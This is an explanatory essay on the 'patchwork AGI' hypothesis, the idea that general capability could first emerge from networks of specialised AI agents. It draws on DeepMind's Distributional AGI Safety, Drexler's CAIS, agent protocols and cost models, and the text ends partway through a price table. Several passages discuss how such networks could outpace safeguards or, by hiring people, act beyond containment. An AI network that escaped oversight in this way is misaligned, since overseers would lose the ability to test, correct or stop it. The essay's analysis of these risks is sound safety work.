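# Patchwork AGI: general capability from networks of AI agents, and how to keep such networks safe

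## What a patchwork AGI would be

Patchwork AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that consists of many AI agents working together, none of which is general on its own. AGI here means a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. The patchwork hypothesis is that general capability may appear first in a network of agents, much as a research institute can handle a problem that spans several disciplines even though nobody on its staff could do so alone. People usually expect AGI to arrive as a single model or agent that one company trains, tests and releases.

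Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the hypothesis in this form in *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. The underlying idea appeared earlier in Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model of advanced AI as many bounded services instead of one general agent. The 2025 paper mainly adds a discussion of the safety problem. Most methods for testing an AI system, or for aligning its goals with what people want, deal with one system at a time. If general capability belongs to a network whose members come from a dozen firms, every member can pass its own tests without anyone having tested the network. The paper proposes four layers of safeguards, from market rules inside the network to regulation outside it.

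### The parts of an agent network

A model is a trained program, such as a large language model, that turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a model together with the instructions, memory and tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as a calculator or a database query. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. A communication protocol is a shared set of rules for messages that lets software from different makers work together without custom code for each pair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how models and agents connect to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results.

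*A2A and MCP*, a page of the A2A Project's protocol documentation, distinguishes tools from agents by how they behave. A tool usually gives one predictable response to one request, whereas an agent plans, keeps track of a task over a long exchange and is harder to predict. In the page's example, a mechanic agent at a car repair shop uses MCP to run a scanner that reads the car's error codes, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. An agent may also offer one of its simpler skills through MCP as if it were a tool, so an outside observer may undercount the agents in a network.

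In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate work without a person arranging the handover. The first stable version of the protocol came out in March 2026 with signed cards, which let an agent verify another's identity. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the software kits developers use to build with MCP are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Both figures come from the protocols' promoters, and neither measures how much work agents pass to each other. But the means of connecting agents exist and are spreading, and Tomašev and colleagues think this may matter as much for general capability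 as any improvement in the agents' own skills.

### The hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues define a patchwork AGI as a group of sub-AGI agents with complementary skills and affordances. A sub-AGI agent falls short of AGI on its own. Its affordances are what it can do in its situation, which depends on its tools, data and permissions as much as on its skill.

Their argument starts from the uneven abilities of current systems, which can reason at PhD level about hard problems but fail at easy ones. One agent may be strong where another is weak, so agents can route each task to the one with the best skill or the right tool. If none is good enough, they can split the task, restate it or work on it together. This lets the group get around limits on individual agents, such as how much text a model can take in at once. They also argue that a frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, and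 that demand for cheaper specialists maintains the variety such a network needs.

Part of this evidence is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues cite a time horizon below three hours for most models on software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, the research organisation which measures time horizons, estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Other agents would now have smaller gaps to fill, at least in software.

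The network could resemble a firm, in which agents share a goal and act as one body, or a market, in which agents pursue their own ends and exchange information through prices. In both, general capability would be a property of the interactions between agents rather than of any one agent, as *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) restates the hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this sense a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

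Under their criterion, a network counts as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to pass a threshold for general intelligence. They do not specify the number of domains or the threshold, and they allow that there may be no clear moment when a network becomes an AGI.

### A financial report divided among four agents

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a client who wants a financial analysis of a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B, which can search, to find market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue, net income and other key figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses these figures and the market news to analyse trends. Agent A then summarises the results.

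Agent A can divide the job and combine the results, B can search, C can extract data, and D can run computations. None of them can deliver the report alone. Agent B would have filings that it couldn't parse, and Agent D could run code but would have no figures to run it on. Financial analysis is here a collective capability, which means that the network can do it but no member can do it alone.

Tomašev and colleagues offer this example as an illustration and did not build or test the four agents. They assume without testing that no single agent could do the whole job, which depends at least as much on the agents' affordances as on their intelligence. If Agent D had a search tool and a document parser, it might well produce the report alone. The network would then no longer have a capability that each of its members lacks, even though no model had changed. A network that only writes financial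 reports would also be too narrow to count as a patchwork AGI. It would have to handle contracts, lesson plans, software faults and most other things that people routinely do, perhaps with different agents for each task.

### Four arrangements that people confuse

The same report could come out of four quite different arrangements, and the hypothesis does not cover all of them.

If a bank gives one model a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter, and lets it do everything, the system is still one agent, however many tools it has. The patchwork hypothesis does not cover this case. If such an agent became general, it would be a monolithic AGI, meaning AGI reached by a single model or agent.

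Now suppose that the bank runs twenty copies of one model, each on a different company's filings. Whether this counts depends on what differs between the copies. Tomašev and colleagues expressly allow that the members of a patchwork may be copies of a single base model, and they see an advantage in it, since copies are less likely to be at odds with one another. Copies can also become specialists through their scaffolding, the code and instructions around a model that direct its steps, because scaffolding that helps in one domain may cost ability in others. Copies with different tools or scaffolding can therefore form a patchwork. Twenty identical copies with identical tools are a borderline case. Between them they can take in more text than one copy can, which removes one of the limits on a single agent, but they have no complementary skills, and the definition requires those. (If the base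 model is already general, copying it yields many AGIs and no patchwork.)

The definition clearly covers different specialists under one operator, as when the bank runs Agents A to D itself. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about this arrangement when a developer sets out to build AGI from modules, because the developer can add safeguards along the way. They worry mainly about networks that become general without anyone intending it. This could also happen under a single operator. A bank that adds an agent for filings one year and an agent for tax the next, each to save money, could end up with a combined ability that nobody designed.

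The central case is an open network with many owners. Agent A belongs to the bank, B to a news service, C to a software firm and D to a cloud provider. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, describes the personal assistants of two users who want the same holiday accommodation. The assistants negotiate through a third agent, and one assistant accepts payment to give way. Different people and organisations control the agents in such a system, so perhaps no party can see the state of the whole system.

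Agents with different owners already make simple exchanges. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is integrating with it so that users can send messages and start calls through the assistant. An open patchwork would need links of this kind, though placing a call through a phone assistant is a very modest example. Agents can also belong to the same network without pooling their skills. The two holiday assistants are competing for a room, and they may not be able to do anything together that they couldn't do separately.

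### How a network could become general

A network may simply accumulate skills as new agents join, each able to do something the others can't. The range of tasks it can do then widens without any single step that an observer would notice. The pace depends on the cost of deploying and connecting agents. The network stays sparse while that cost is high, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, Tomašev and colleagues think adoption could rise fast enough to outpace the safeguards.

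The gain could also be sudden. A network may have most of the skills it needs but assign the work badly. For example, Agent A might keep sending the filings to Agent D, which cannot read them. If a better orchestrator replaces A and sends the filings to Agent C, which can, the network can then write the report, even though C and D have not changed. A person or an automated process might make the replacement.

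A patchwork AGI may also have no orchestrator. Agents that can look one another up, as agent cards allow, can ask for help directly or buy the missing skill in a market. It is less obvious how a stable division of labour would arise without anyone assigning roles. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a mathematical model of this.

In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to Go or to Defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each receives 3. If only one goes, it receives 6 and the other receives 2. Agents who randomise, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, average 2.5 each, while pairs that reliably take opposite roles average 4. Roles therefore gain each agent an average of 1.5 per encounter, provided that it can tell which role to take. Each agent infers its role from a noisy signal of how its record of past actions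 compares with its partner's. Acting on the signal makes its record more distinct and easier to read the next time.

Whether this feedback takes hold depends on a quantity that Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain, Λ. It is a product: it rises with the persistence of the agents' records, the agents' ability to draw inferences, the clarity of the signal and the strength of the conventions that tie roles to situations. Below 1, differences between agents fade. Above 1, they sustain themselves. With several conventions of relative strength μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the roles that belong to convention k appear when

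Λμₖ = 1, that is, when Λ reaches 1/μₖ.

If the strengths are, to use invented values, 1, 1/2 and 1/4, roles appear one set at a time as the gain rises, at Λ = 1, 2 and 4. If all three strengths equal 1, all the roles appear together at Λ = 1. The same equation therefore produces either gradual or sudden emergence, depending on the spread of the strengths.

Only the product matters at the threshold, so an operator can cross it by improving the signal or the matching of partners without changing any agent. Tests of single agents would miss this change. However, orchestration cannot start the process if agent ability is below a certain level, no matter how good the orchestration is. These results come from theory and supporting simulations of a game chosen because it rewards taking on roles, and Puelma Touzel took no measurements from deployed agents. Puelma Touzel interprets the coordinated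 population as the model's counterpart of a patchwork AGI, but this does not follow from the equations, and stable roles alone do not make a population generally capable.

### The weaker form, in which people do some of the work

A network that lacks some human ability might hire a human to supply it. Tomašev and colleagues accept this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that people do only narrow, specialised tasks or tasks that require physical action, while the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work. This condition answers their own objection that a network with a person in the loop may easily match what people can do, which would make the notion trivial.

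The weaker form applies if Agent A decides what the report is for and pays an accountant to check a footnote and a driver to photograph a warehouse. If an analyst instead picks the question, reads the drafts and has Agent D redo the trends, the bank just has an employee who uses AI. The weaker form makes containment harder, because a network that can hire people can act where it has no connection of its own.

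The condition is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same paper, which describes orchestration and verification as the main human role in a mature economy of agents. The weaker form reserves orchestration for the agents, so an economy like that could be enormously capable and still fall outside the definition. Applying the definition requires knowing who sets the goals and who assigns the work, not just how many people are involved.

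Anyone responsible for such a network has to judge whether general capability is likely to appear in it, and whether a group of specialists does a given job better or more cheaply than one general model. They must also decide how freely the agents may interact with the outside world, what rules they trade under, who is responsible for what they do, what would count as a dangerous rise in collective capability, and who may stop the network if that happens. Regulators must also adapt laws about single models to networks with many parts and, often, many owners.

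## Judging whether general capability would appear first in a network

Tomašev and colleagues call the patchwork route highly plausible, though the network they have in mind is a future one, much larger and better connected than today's. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Skills are uneven. No agent is good enough at everything, but for almost any task that people routinely do, some agent is good enough.
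2. Coordination is becoming cheap. It costs little to find that agent, hand it the task and use the result.
3. Division of labour pays. People will build and connect specialists because this gets work done for less than one agent that does everything.
4. So a network will cover the full range of human tasks before any single model does.

Some notation helps to show how much the premises have to carry. Let s(i, d) be the score of agent i in domain d, and let T be the score that people routinely reach. An agent is general when its worst score is at least T, so what matters for single agents is how high the best all-rounder's worst score is:

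max over agents of [min over domains of s(i, d)].

A network sends each task to whichever agent does it best, so what matters for the network is its weakest domain after that choice:

min over domains of [max over agents of s(i, d)].

The network's number can never be the lower of the two, since in every domain the network can at least call on the best all-rounder. With invented scores and T = 70:

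| | Writing code | Reading filings | Negotiating | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent Y | 55 | 85 | 60 | 55 |
| Agent Z | 50 | 65 | 75 | 50 |
| Network of X, Y and Z | 90 | 85 | 75 | 75 |

No agent comes close to scoring 70 in every domain, but the network passes. This assumes that nothing is lost when one agent hands a task to another. If each handover loses 6 points to garbled instructions and missing context, the network negotiates at 69 and fails. It also fails if Agent Z negotiates at 60, however good its orchestrator is, because no other member does better. The calculation also assumes that tasks divide neatly by domain, but a negotiation that depends on a detail in a filing may need a single agent with both skills.

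The unevenness premise requires different agents to have different gaps. Tomašev and colleagues list what a general system would need, including perception, memory, theory of mind and creativity, and say that no model comes close to having all of it. This shows that each agent has gaps, but not that other agents fill them. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues list what current models lack on the way to human-level AGI: near-unlimited context, the ability to keep learning after training, and robust decisions in interactive settings. Models tend to share these gaps. A network can get round a short context by dividing documents among its agents, and shared records can partly make up for the agents' inability to keep learning. It is harder to see how agents that each decide badly in unfamiliar situations would decide well together.

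For the coordination premise to hold, agents also need more than a common message format. Tomašev and colleagues themselves point to the "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopted electricity or computers lost measured productivity while they reorganised and gained only later. Agents that can already exchange messages may likewise take years to develop a useful division of labour.

### Drexler's case for services instead of one agent

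The fullest argument for a distributed route is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that predates the systems it now seems to describe. It begins by noting that people produce AI systems through research and development and use them to perform tasks. Drexler calls the performance of a task a service, whatever kind of program does it.

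The services in CAIS are mostly bounded, meaning each has a limited task and limited resources. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its job would still end once it had turned one text into another. Optimising it for quality and efficiency would make it spend its computation only on translating. Drexler argues that a system can have very broad knowledge and a very narrow task, so a highly intelligent system needn't have plans for the world.

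A fixed collection of bounded services would not be general, since clients will always think of something new. Drexler therefore treats development itself as a service. He argues that AI will let people automate more and more human tasks, including the parts of AI research they still do by hand. The resulting development services interpret a client's request, suggest a design, build and test it, monitor its performance and upgrade it. When a client brings a task that no existing service covers, these services produce one that does. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) says that the comprehensiveness of CAIS fills the role that generality plays in AGI.

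Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that cover regions of it. A task that falls on a tile gets a quick answer. A task that falls in a gap goes to a slower system that can train a new service for it and, if that fails, to a still broader research system that uses more resources. A program can match tasks with services by representing both as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things lie near each other, and looking up the service nearest to the task. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. Finding a specialist therefore took little computing time in 2019, at least if somebody had described its abilities accurately.

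Drexler disputes two reasons for expecting people to build a single agent that can do everything. The first is that self-improving AI would almost inevitably become such an agent. He replies that AI technology can improve through the whole research process, in which stable systems build other stable systems and no program has to rewrite itself. The second is that a unified agent would be too valuable to resist. He replies that customers value a service for its scope, quality, reliability and cost, and no single service requires every skill. Designing spacecraft, for example, doesn't require knowing how to comfort patients. A unified agent would need all the same functions as the collection of services, and combining them in one opaque system would hide the complexity without reducing it. Separate components can be tested individually, reused, and set to check one another's work.

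He also thinks that knowledge is easy to divide among separate systems. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations depend on each other very little, so different systems can learn them in parallel, and there is little to gain by merging the day-to-day work.

Drexler expects people to build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, partly because AI services would make the job easier, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. But he claims that the services would come first. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, likewise presents CAIS as a route on which services surpass human abilities before a single AGI agent exists. Drexler's slides describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and because it is partly a recommendation, it is a little less reliable as a forecast.

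The forecast has a mixed record. In 2019 Drexler observed that one network recognised faces, another played Go and a third translated French. He found it hard to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. A single large language model now translates, writes code, reads images and answers questions about chemistry. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialists in current AI collectives are often just a generalist model with a particular prompt, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

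One of Drexler's own examples now seems to count against the view that general capability would appear first in a network of agents. He describes a translation model with thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, and a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles, so the division of labour arose inside one model. Genewein and colleagues note that the same technique now lets single models reach trillions of parameters. Even if division of labour is useful, most of it could take place within models, in which case general capability may not appear first in a network.

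### The argument that intelligence has always been social

More recently, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), writers at Google, reached the distributed view from biology and the study of human groups. Their paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calls the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan for longer than any of their members could. In their best example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts as part of an accounting system that was functionally more intelligent than he was, without understanding what the system did for the economy.

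They add some evidence from current models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out intermediate steps before they answer. In earlier work with other colleagues, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that these steps contain something like a debate, with questions and corrections from several perspectives. Nobody had trained the models to debate in this way, and training that rewarded only correct answers increased the behavior. The models did better on hard problems when the researchers amplified the debate.

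I hesitate to count this finding as evidence for the patchwork hypothesis, which is about several agents. If one model can hold the debate by itself, it gets at least some of the benefit of a group without having to connect several agents. The historical analogy gives a reason to expect groups to outdo individuals eventually, but it doesn't help predict whether a group of AI agents will reach the human range months before a single model or years after. People are also permanent members of the societies that Evans and colleagues describe, and a network in which people set the goals does not meet even the weaker definition of patchwork AGI.

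Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) come closer to the hypothesis in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, a September essay for the DeepMind Institute. They suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, reports in the blog post *Agent networks* that they also claim a good orchestration layer can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. That would matter a great deal if it held across many domains. But a network could exceed any one model without being the first place general capability appears. A large company can do more than any one of its employees, for example, even though they all had general intelligence before they were hired.

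Genewein and colleagues place the collective route after AGI. They discuss four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. These are scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents that are already AGIs, and AI that improves AI. They don't deny that a network of lesser agents could reach AGI first, but they say human-level AGI will require some advances in the models themselves, such as better memory or continual learning. If that is right, organising agents into a network won't be enough on its own.

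(These papers are not independent of one another. Matija Franklin is an author of both Google DeepMind papers, and Bratton and Agüera y Arcas wrote both of the social ones.)

### Why the parts might merge

CAIS drew criticism from the start. Richard Ngo, who talked with Drexler over several months before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought the ideas were important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Several parts of the argument are open to challenge.

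One objection comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that an agent, which can act, will beat a tool, which only answers. An agent can choose what data to learn from, which calculation to run next and which experiment to try, so it becomes more capable as well as more useful, and it needn't wait for a person to carry out its advice. Drexler can reply that CAIS already includes agents, as products with bounded jobs. The objection has less force against the patchwork hypothesis, because the members of a patchwork are agents from the beginning. But if an agent gains by controlling its own tools and learning from the results, it may also gain by absorbing the work of the agents next to it, since it would then see the whole task and learn from the outcome more easily than a chain of separately owned specialists could.

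Drexler's account of demand also seems to leave out buyers who want an AI to make money by any means it can find, with little supervision. These buyers want something open-ended rather than a specific service such as translation or design. A collection of bounded services would meet that demand only if another system decided what to do with them, and that system would look a lot like the unified agent that was supposed to be unnecessary. A defender can fairly reply that the deciding system is just another component, but the more of the thinking it does, the less informative it is to call the whole a network.

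Séb Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, defends the distributed view on economic grounds. Models cost money to run and have finite context, so Krier (2025) thinks it is probably wrong to expect one "genius" to do everything. He says that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition, that there is still a lot to gain from organising models better, and that most of the value will come from products built on models. In another post, reproduced in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he follows Richard Danzig in comparing AI to a stock market or a government office, which are alien intelligences of a sort that nobody thinks of as a rival species.

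*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, a reply to Krier's remark about products, objects that he treats AGI as a tool when it will be an agent. The title also suggests another point, which may not be the intended one. The two halves of a brain share information directly, without contracts or prices. If a single system can hold all the relevant skills, it avoids the cost of trading between specialists. Krier's premises allow for this. He grants that smarter agents are better, and his argument from finite context and running costs weakens as contexts grow and costs fall. How quickly that happens and how large the price gap is between specialists and general models are empirical questions.

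These objections are reasons to expect that somebody will soon try to make one system do whatever a network can do. They bear on whether general capability would appear first in a network, but I don't think any of them shows that a network can't become general.

### What "first" is worth

If a network includes the best available model, its orchestrator can always give that model the entire task. Apart from routing mistakes, the network can therefore do at least what the model can, and it will reach general capability no later than the model does. The claim that general capability will appear first in a network is then nearly trivial, unless the network is well ahead of the model.

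The definition of patchwork AGI makes the same point in another way. Every member must fall short of AGI, so a patchwork AGI can exist only from the day the network passes the threshold until the day one of its members does. If coordination adds m points to the best model's score, and that score rises by r points a year, this window lasts

m / r years.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rises by about 15 points a year. At that rate, if a network scored 3 points higher than the best single model (an invented figure), it would be ahead by 3/15 of a year, or about 2.4 months.

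Release delays shorten the network's lead further, because an open network can use only the models that developers have released. If a developer keeps its best model internal for three months, the outside network runs three months behind. Its margin is worth only 2.4 months, so the single model reaches general capability first, by about 0.6 months, and very few people are in a position to notice.

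An index can understate a network's lead in generality, because it combines results from many tests while generality depends on the worst domain. In the table above, the network's worst score was 20 points better than the best all-rounder's, even though the network was no better than Agent X at code. If single models keep one or two weaknesses that a specialist can cover, a network with a small lead on an index could reach generality long before they do. A better estimate of the window would use the margin and the rate of progress in the weakest domain, though both are likely to be harder to find than a headline index.

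Progress may also come in lumps. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AI advances mostly through many modest steps, as other technologies do, and that we shouldn't expect one project to leap far ahead. If progress is lumpier than he thinks, networks are less likely to reach AGI first, but their lead is longer when they do. Suppose that new models arrive every four months and each adds 5 points, while coordination still adds 3. The network of existing models reaches AGI before the next model only if the threshold lies within 3 points of the current best. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 5-point gap, the chance is 60%, and the lead is then four months. If instead one model a year adds 15 points, the chance falls to 20%, and the lead is twelve months. In both cases the average lead is 2.4 months, the same as with smooth progress, if we count the lead as zero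 when the network doesn't come first.

These numbers do little to weaken the case for safeguards, which doesn't depend much on whether general capability appears first in a network or in a single system. Tomašev and colleagues say that the same kind of governance may be needed for AGI-level systems that interact with one another, and Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as a route to capabilities beyond AGI. If a network is first by only a short time, there will be little time to prepare safeguards before a single system follows, and the network will still exist afterward.

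### Faster single models as counter-evidence

Tomašev and colleagues support the unevenness premise partly with the three-hour time horizon, but METR has since estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more. Their figure could still be true because it is about most models, and many of those in use are small and cheap. But the best model matters more than the typical one for judging whether general capability would appear first in a network.

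Longer horizons do remove one reason for a network. If an agent loses track of a task after three hours, a two-day job has to be split among many agents, or among many fresh copies of the same agent. An agent that can work for two days has less need to split the job. Every such improvement shifts work from the network to its most capable agent.

That doesn't show that the margin is shrinking, because the network gets the better model too, and better members may cooperate better. In Puelma Touzel's mathematical model of role-taking, orchestration couldn't start a division of labour until the agents had reached a certain ability. If the same is true of real networks, rapid gains in single models might finally make them work. METR's figure also concerns software, where models have had abundant training data and clear tests of success. A model can be excellent at long programming jobs and still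 be poor at judging how people are reacting in a negotiation.

Growth in computing power is similarly ambiguous, because a developer can use it to build a larger model or to run more copies of the present one. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms. They point out that running more copies doesn't make any copy smarter, but the copies could form a large organisation that is collectively much more capable than its members.

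So the time horizons weaken the evidence that Tomašev and colleagues give for unevenness, and leave open how large a lead the best group of agents has over the best single agent. Repeated comparisons of the two, each made at the same date and over many domains, would help to judge the hypothesis. If the lead shrinks with each generation of models, the hypothesis becomes doubtful, because it requires the network to be ahead when general capability is first reached, not merely today. If the lead holds or grows, the rapid progress of single models is no objection to the hypothesis.

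### Single products with many agents inside

Such a comparison needs a rule for telling a group from a single agent, and current products make the two hard to tell apart. Krier describes many code-editing environments as "essentially crystallized multi agent systems". Bratton and colleagues, quoted by Neely, say that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude". Evans and colleagues describe agents that, given a difficult task, start copies of themselves, assign each copy a subtask and combine the results.

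Suppose the bank from the earlier example buys an assistant that writes financial reports. It is sold as a single product, but it starts one copy of itself to search, another to read filings and a third to run calculations. If a later version had general capability, a supporter of the hypothesis could say that this capability appeared first in a network, because no copy could have achieved it alone. A critic could say that one company built, tested and released one product, as people had always expected. Both would be describing the system correctly, and the hypothesis doesn't predict much if its supporters can count either outcome as confirmation.

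Forecasters should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a network. If every product with subagents counts, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy and perhaps likely, but it loses most of what made it worrying, because the assistant's developer can test the complete system before release and withdraw it afterwards. For oversight, I think the better criterion is whether any one party can do that testing. By that criterion, the assistant is monolithic until it starts hiring agents that belong to other firms. It then counts as a network, possibly without any change to its underlying model.

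With the line drawn there, the hypothesis is a real prediction, but a less likely one. A single developer can connect its newest model to as many copies and tools as it likes, months before outsiders see it. An open network has to overcome that head start with skills the developer lacks, in every domain that counts.

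## Working out when specialised models are cheaper than one general model

Tomašev and colleagues expect networks to contain many different agents, partly because a frontier model costs too much for most jobs. If a cheaper specialist can do a job well enough, somebody will presumably build it and connect it to the network. Whether a specialist is cheaper depends on the job, and a buyer can work this out from a few numbers.

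### Trying a small model first

The bank in the earlier example needs Agent C to extract revenue and net income from company filings. It could give every filing to a large general model. It could also use a cascade, in which a small model tries first, a program checks the answer, and the large model takes only the filings that fail the check. The expected cost per filing is then

c_s + v + (1 − q)c_L,

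where c_s is the small model's cost, v the cost of the check, q the share of filings that the small model settles, and c_L the large model's cost. With invented values of $0.02, $0.01, 0.8 and $0.20, the cascade costs $0.07 a filing, against $0.20 if the large model does everything. The two cost the same when q × c_L = c_s + v, which here means q = 0.15. The small model could fail on more than four filings in five and the bank would still save a little.

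The formula overstates the savings from a cascade because it assumes that the large model costs the same on every filing. The filings that the small model gets wrong are probably the long and messy ones, which also cost the most to process with the large model. Suppose the large model costs $0.10 on each of the easy 80% and $0.60 on each of the hard 20%. Its average cost is still $0.20, but the cascade now costs $0.03 + 0.2 × $0.60 = $0.15. The saving drops from 13 cents to 5 because the small model has taken over only the filings that were already cheap. A buyer should therefore measure c_L on the cases that fail the check.

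Unlike a cascade, a router picks a model before either one runs. The bank avoids paying for a failed attempt by the small model when the router correctly identifies a hard request, but the router has to estimate the difficulty from the request alone. Routers suit work where the hard cases are easy to recognise, such as scanned filings in a foreign language. If the small model is very cheap, a cascade is usually better, because a failed attempt costs little and the choice can be based on an actual answer.

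### Costs that the formula leaves out

The cascade also has to pay for coordination, undetected errors and upkeep. Continuing with invented numbers:

| Cost | Per filing | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cascade | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Tokens spent on instructions and handovers | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| One extra undetected error per 100 filings, at $5 each | $0.05 | $0.13 |
| Upkeep of $7,000 a month, over 100,000 filings | $0.07 | $0.20 |

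With a million filings a month, upkeep comes to less than a cent per filing and the cascade costs about $0.14 per filing. With 20,000 filings a month, the cascade costs $0.48 per filing, more than twice as much as the large model.

The table should include only errors beyond those the large model would have made. These extra errors are still the easiest cost to underestimate. At 2.4 per 100 filings, they would cancel the saving, even before counting upkeep. A lax check appears to help because it accepts more answers and so raises q, but it also lets more errors through. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, proposes measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors.

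The cost of coordination depends on caching. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text, and an agent rereads the same instructions and history at every step. Providers store text that a model has already processed and charge much less when the same model reads it again. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cached input makes up 90% of tokens at low reasoning effort but 27% of the cost. Output is under 4% of tokens but more than half of the cost.

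However, one model cannot use another model's cache, so each handover means that some tokens that would have been read from the cache must be read at full price. The study uses Kimi K3's list prices, at which cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as fresh ones. On its figures, if handovers forced the system to read a tenth of its cached tokens afresh, the bill would rise by about 24%, or by about a third at maximum effort.

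### The argument for small specialists

The best-known case for specialised models is NVIDIA's *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025). It defines a small language model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agents. In 2025, that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

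They mainly argue that an agent uses very little of what a large model can do. A model inside an agent may fill in the same kind of tool call thousands of times, and another program reads the result, so an answer in the wrong format is useless however good its content. A small model can learn one format through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. The examples come from the agent's own logs. A firm records the calls, removes sensitive data, groups similar requests and fine-tunes a small model for each group, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. It repeats the process as the work changes.

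Belcak and colleagues say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves between a thirtieth and a tenth of the delay, energy and computation of serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They also estimate the share of model calls that small models could handle in three open-source agent systems: 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They judged these shares from the tasks each system gives its models and did not test them by swapping in small models.

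If every call to the large model costs the same, moving 60% of them to a model at a tenth of the price leaves 46% of the original bill. At a thirtieth of the price, it leaves 42%. Making the small model three times cheaper therefore saves only another 4% of the original bill, so the total saving depends mostly on how many calls the small model can handle. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends something similar to NVIDIA's approach, with small models as the default and large ones kept for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and long documents.

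NVIDIA has a commercial interest here. It sells the processors on which firms would run their own small models, and it made two of the model families that the paper offers as evidence, Nemotron-H and Hymba. (It also sells processors to the developers of large models, so its interest is not all on one side.)

Belcak and colleagues concede that a specialist's servers are harder to keep busy. This is a serious difficulty because an idle processor still costs its owner money. If the bank's specialist is busy 5% of the time and a shared general model 60% of the time, the specialist's owner pays for twelve times as much processor time per unit of work, which more than cancels a tenfold advantage. They treat the question as open, and expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help.

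### The calculation at 2026 prices

A specialised model also has to compete with small general models, which became much cheaper in 2026. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* compares what one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost on different models at 10 November prices. The table adds the cost of the same tokens at the summer prices listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

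| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1 / $6 | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna, November | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 / $30 | $11.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, November | $2 / $10 | $4.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | $16.00 |

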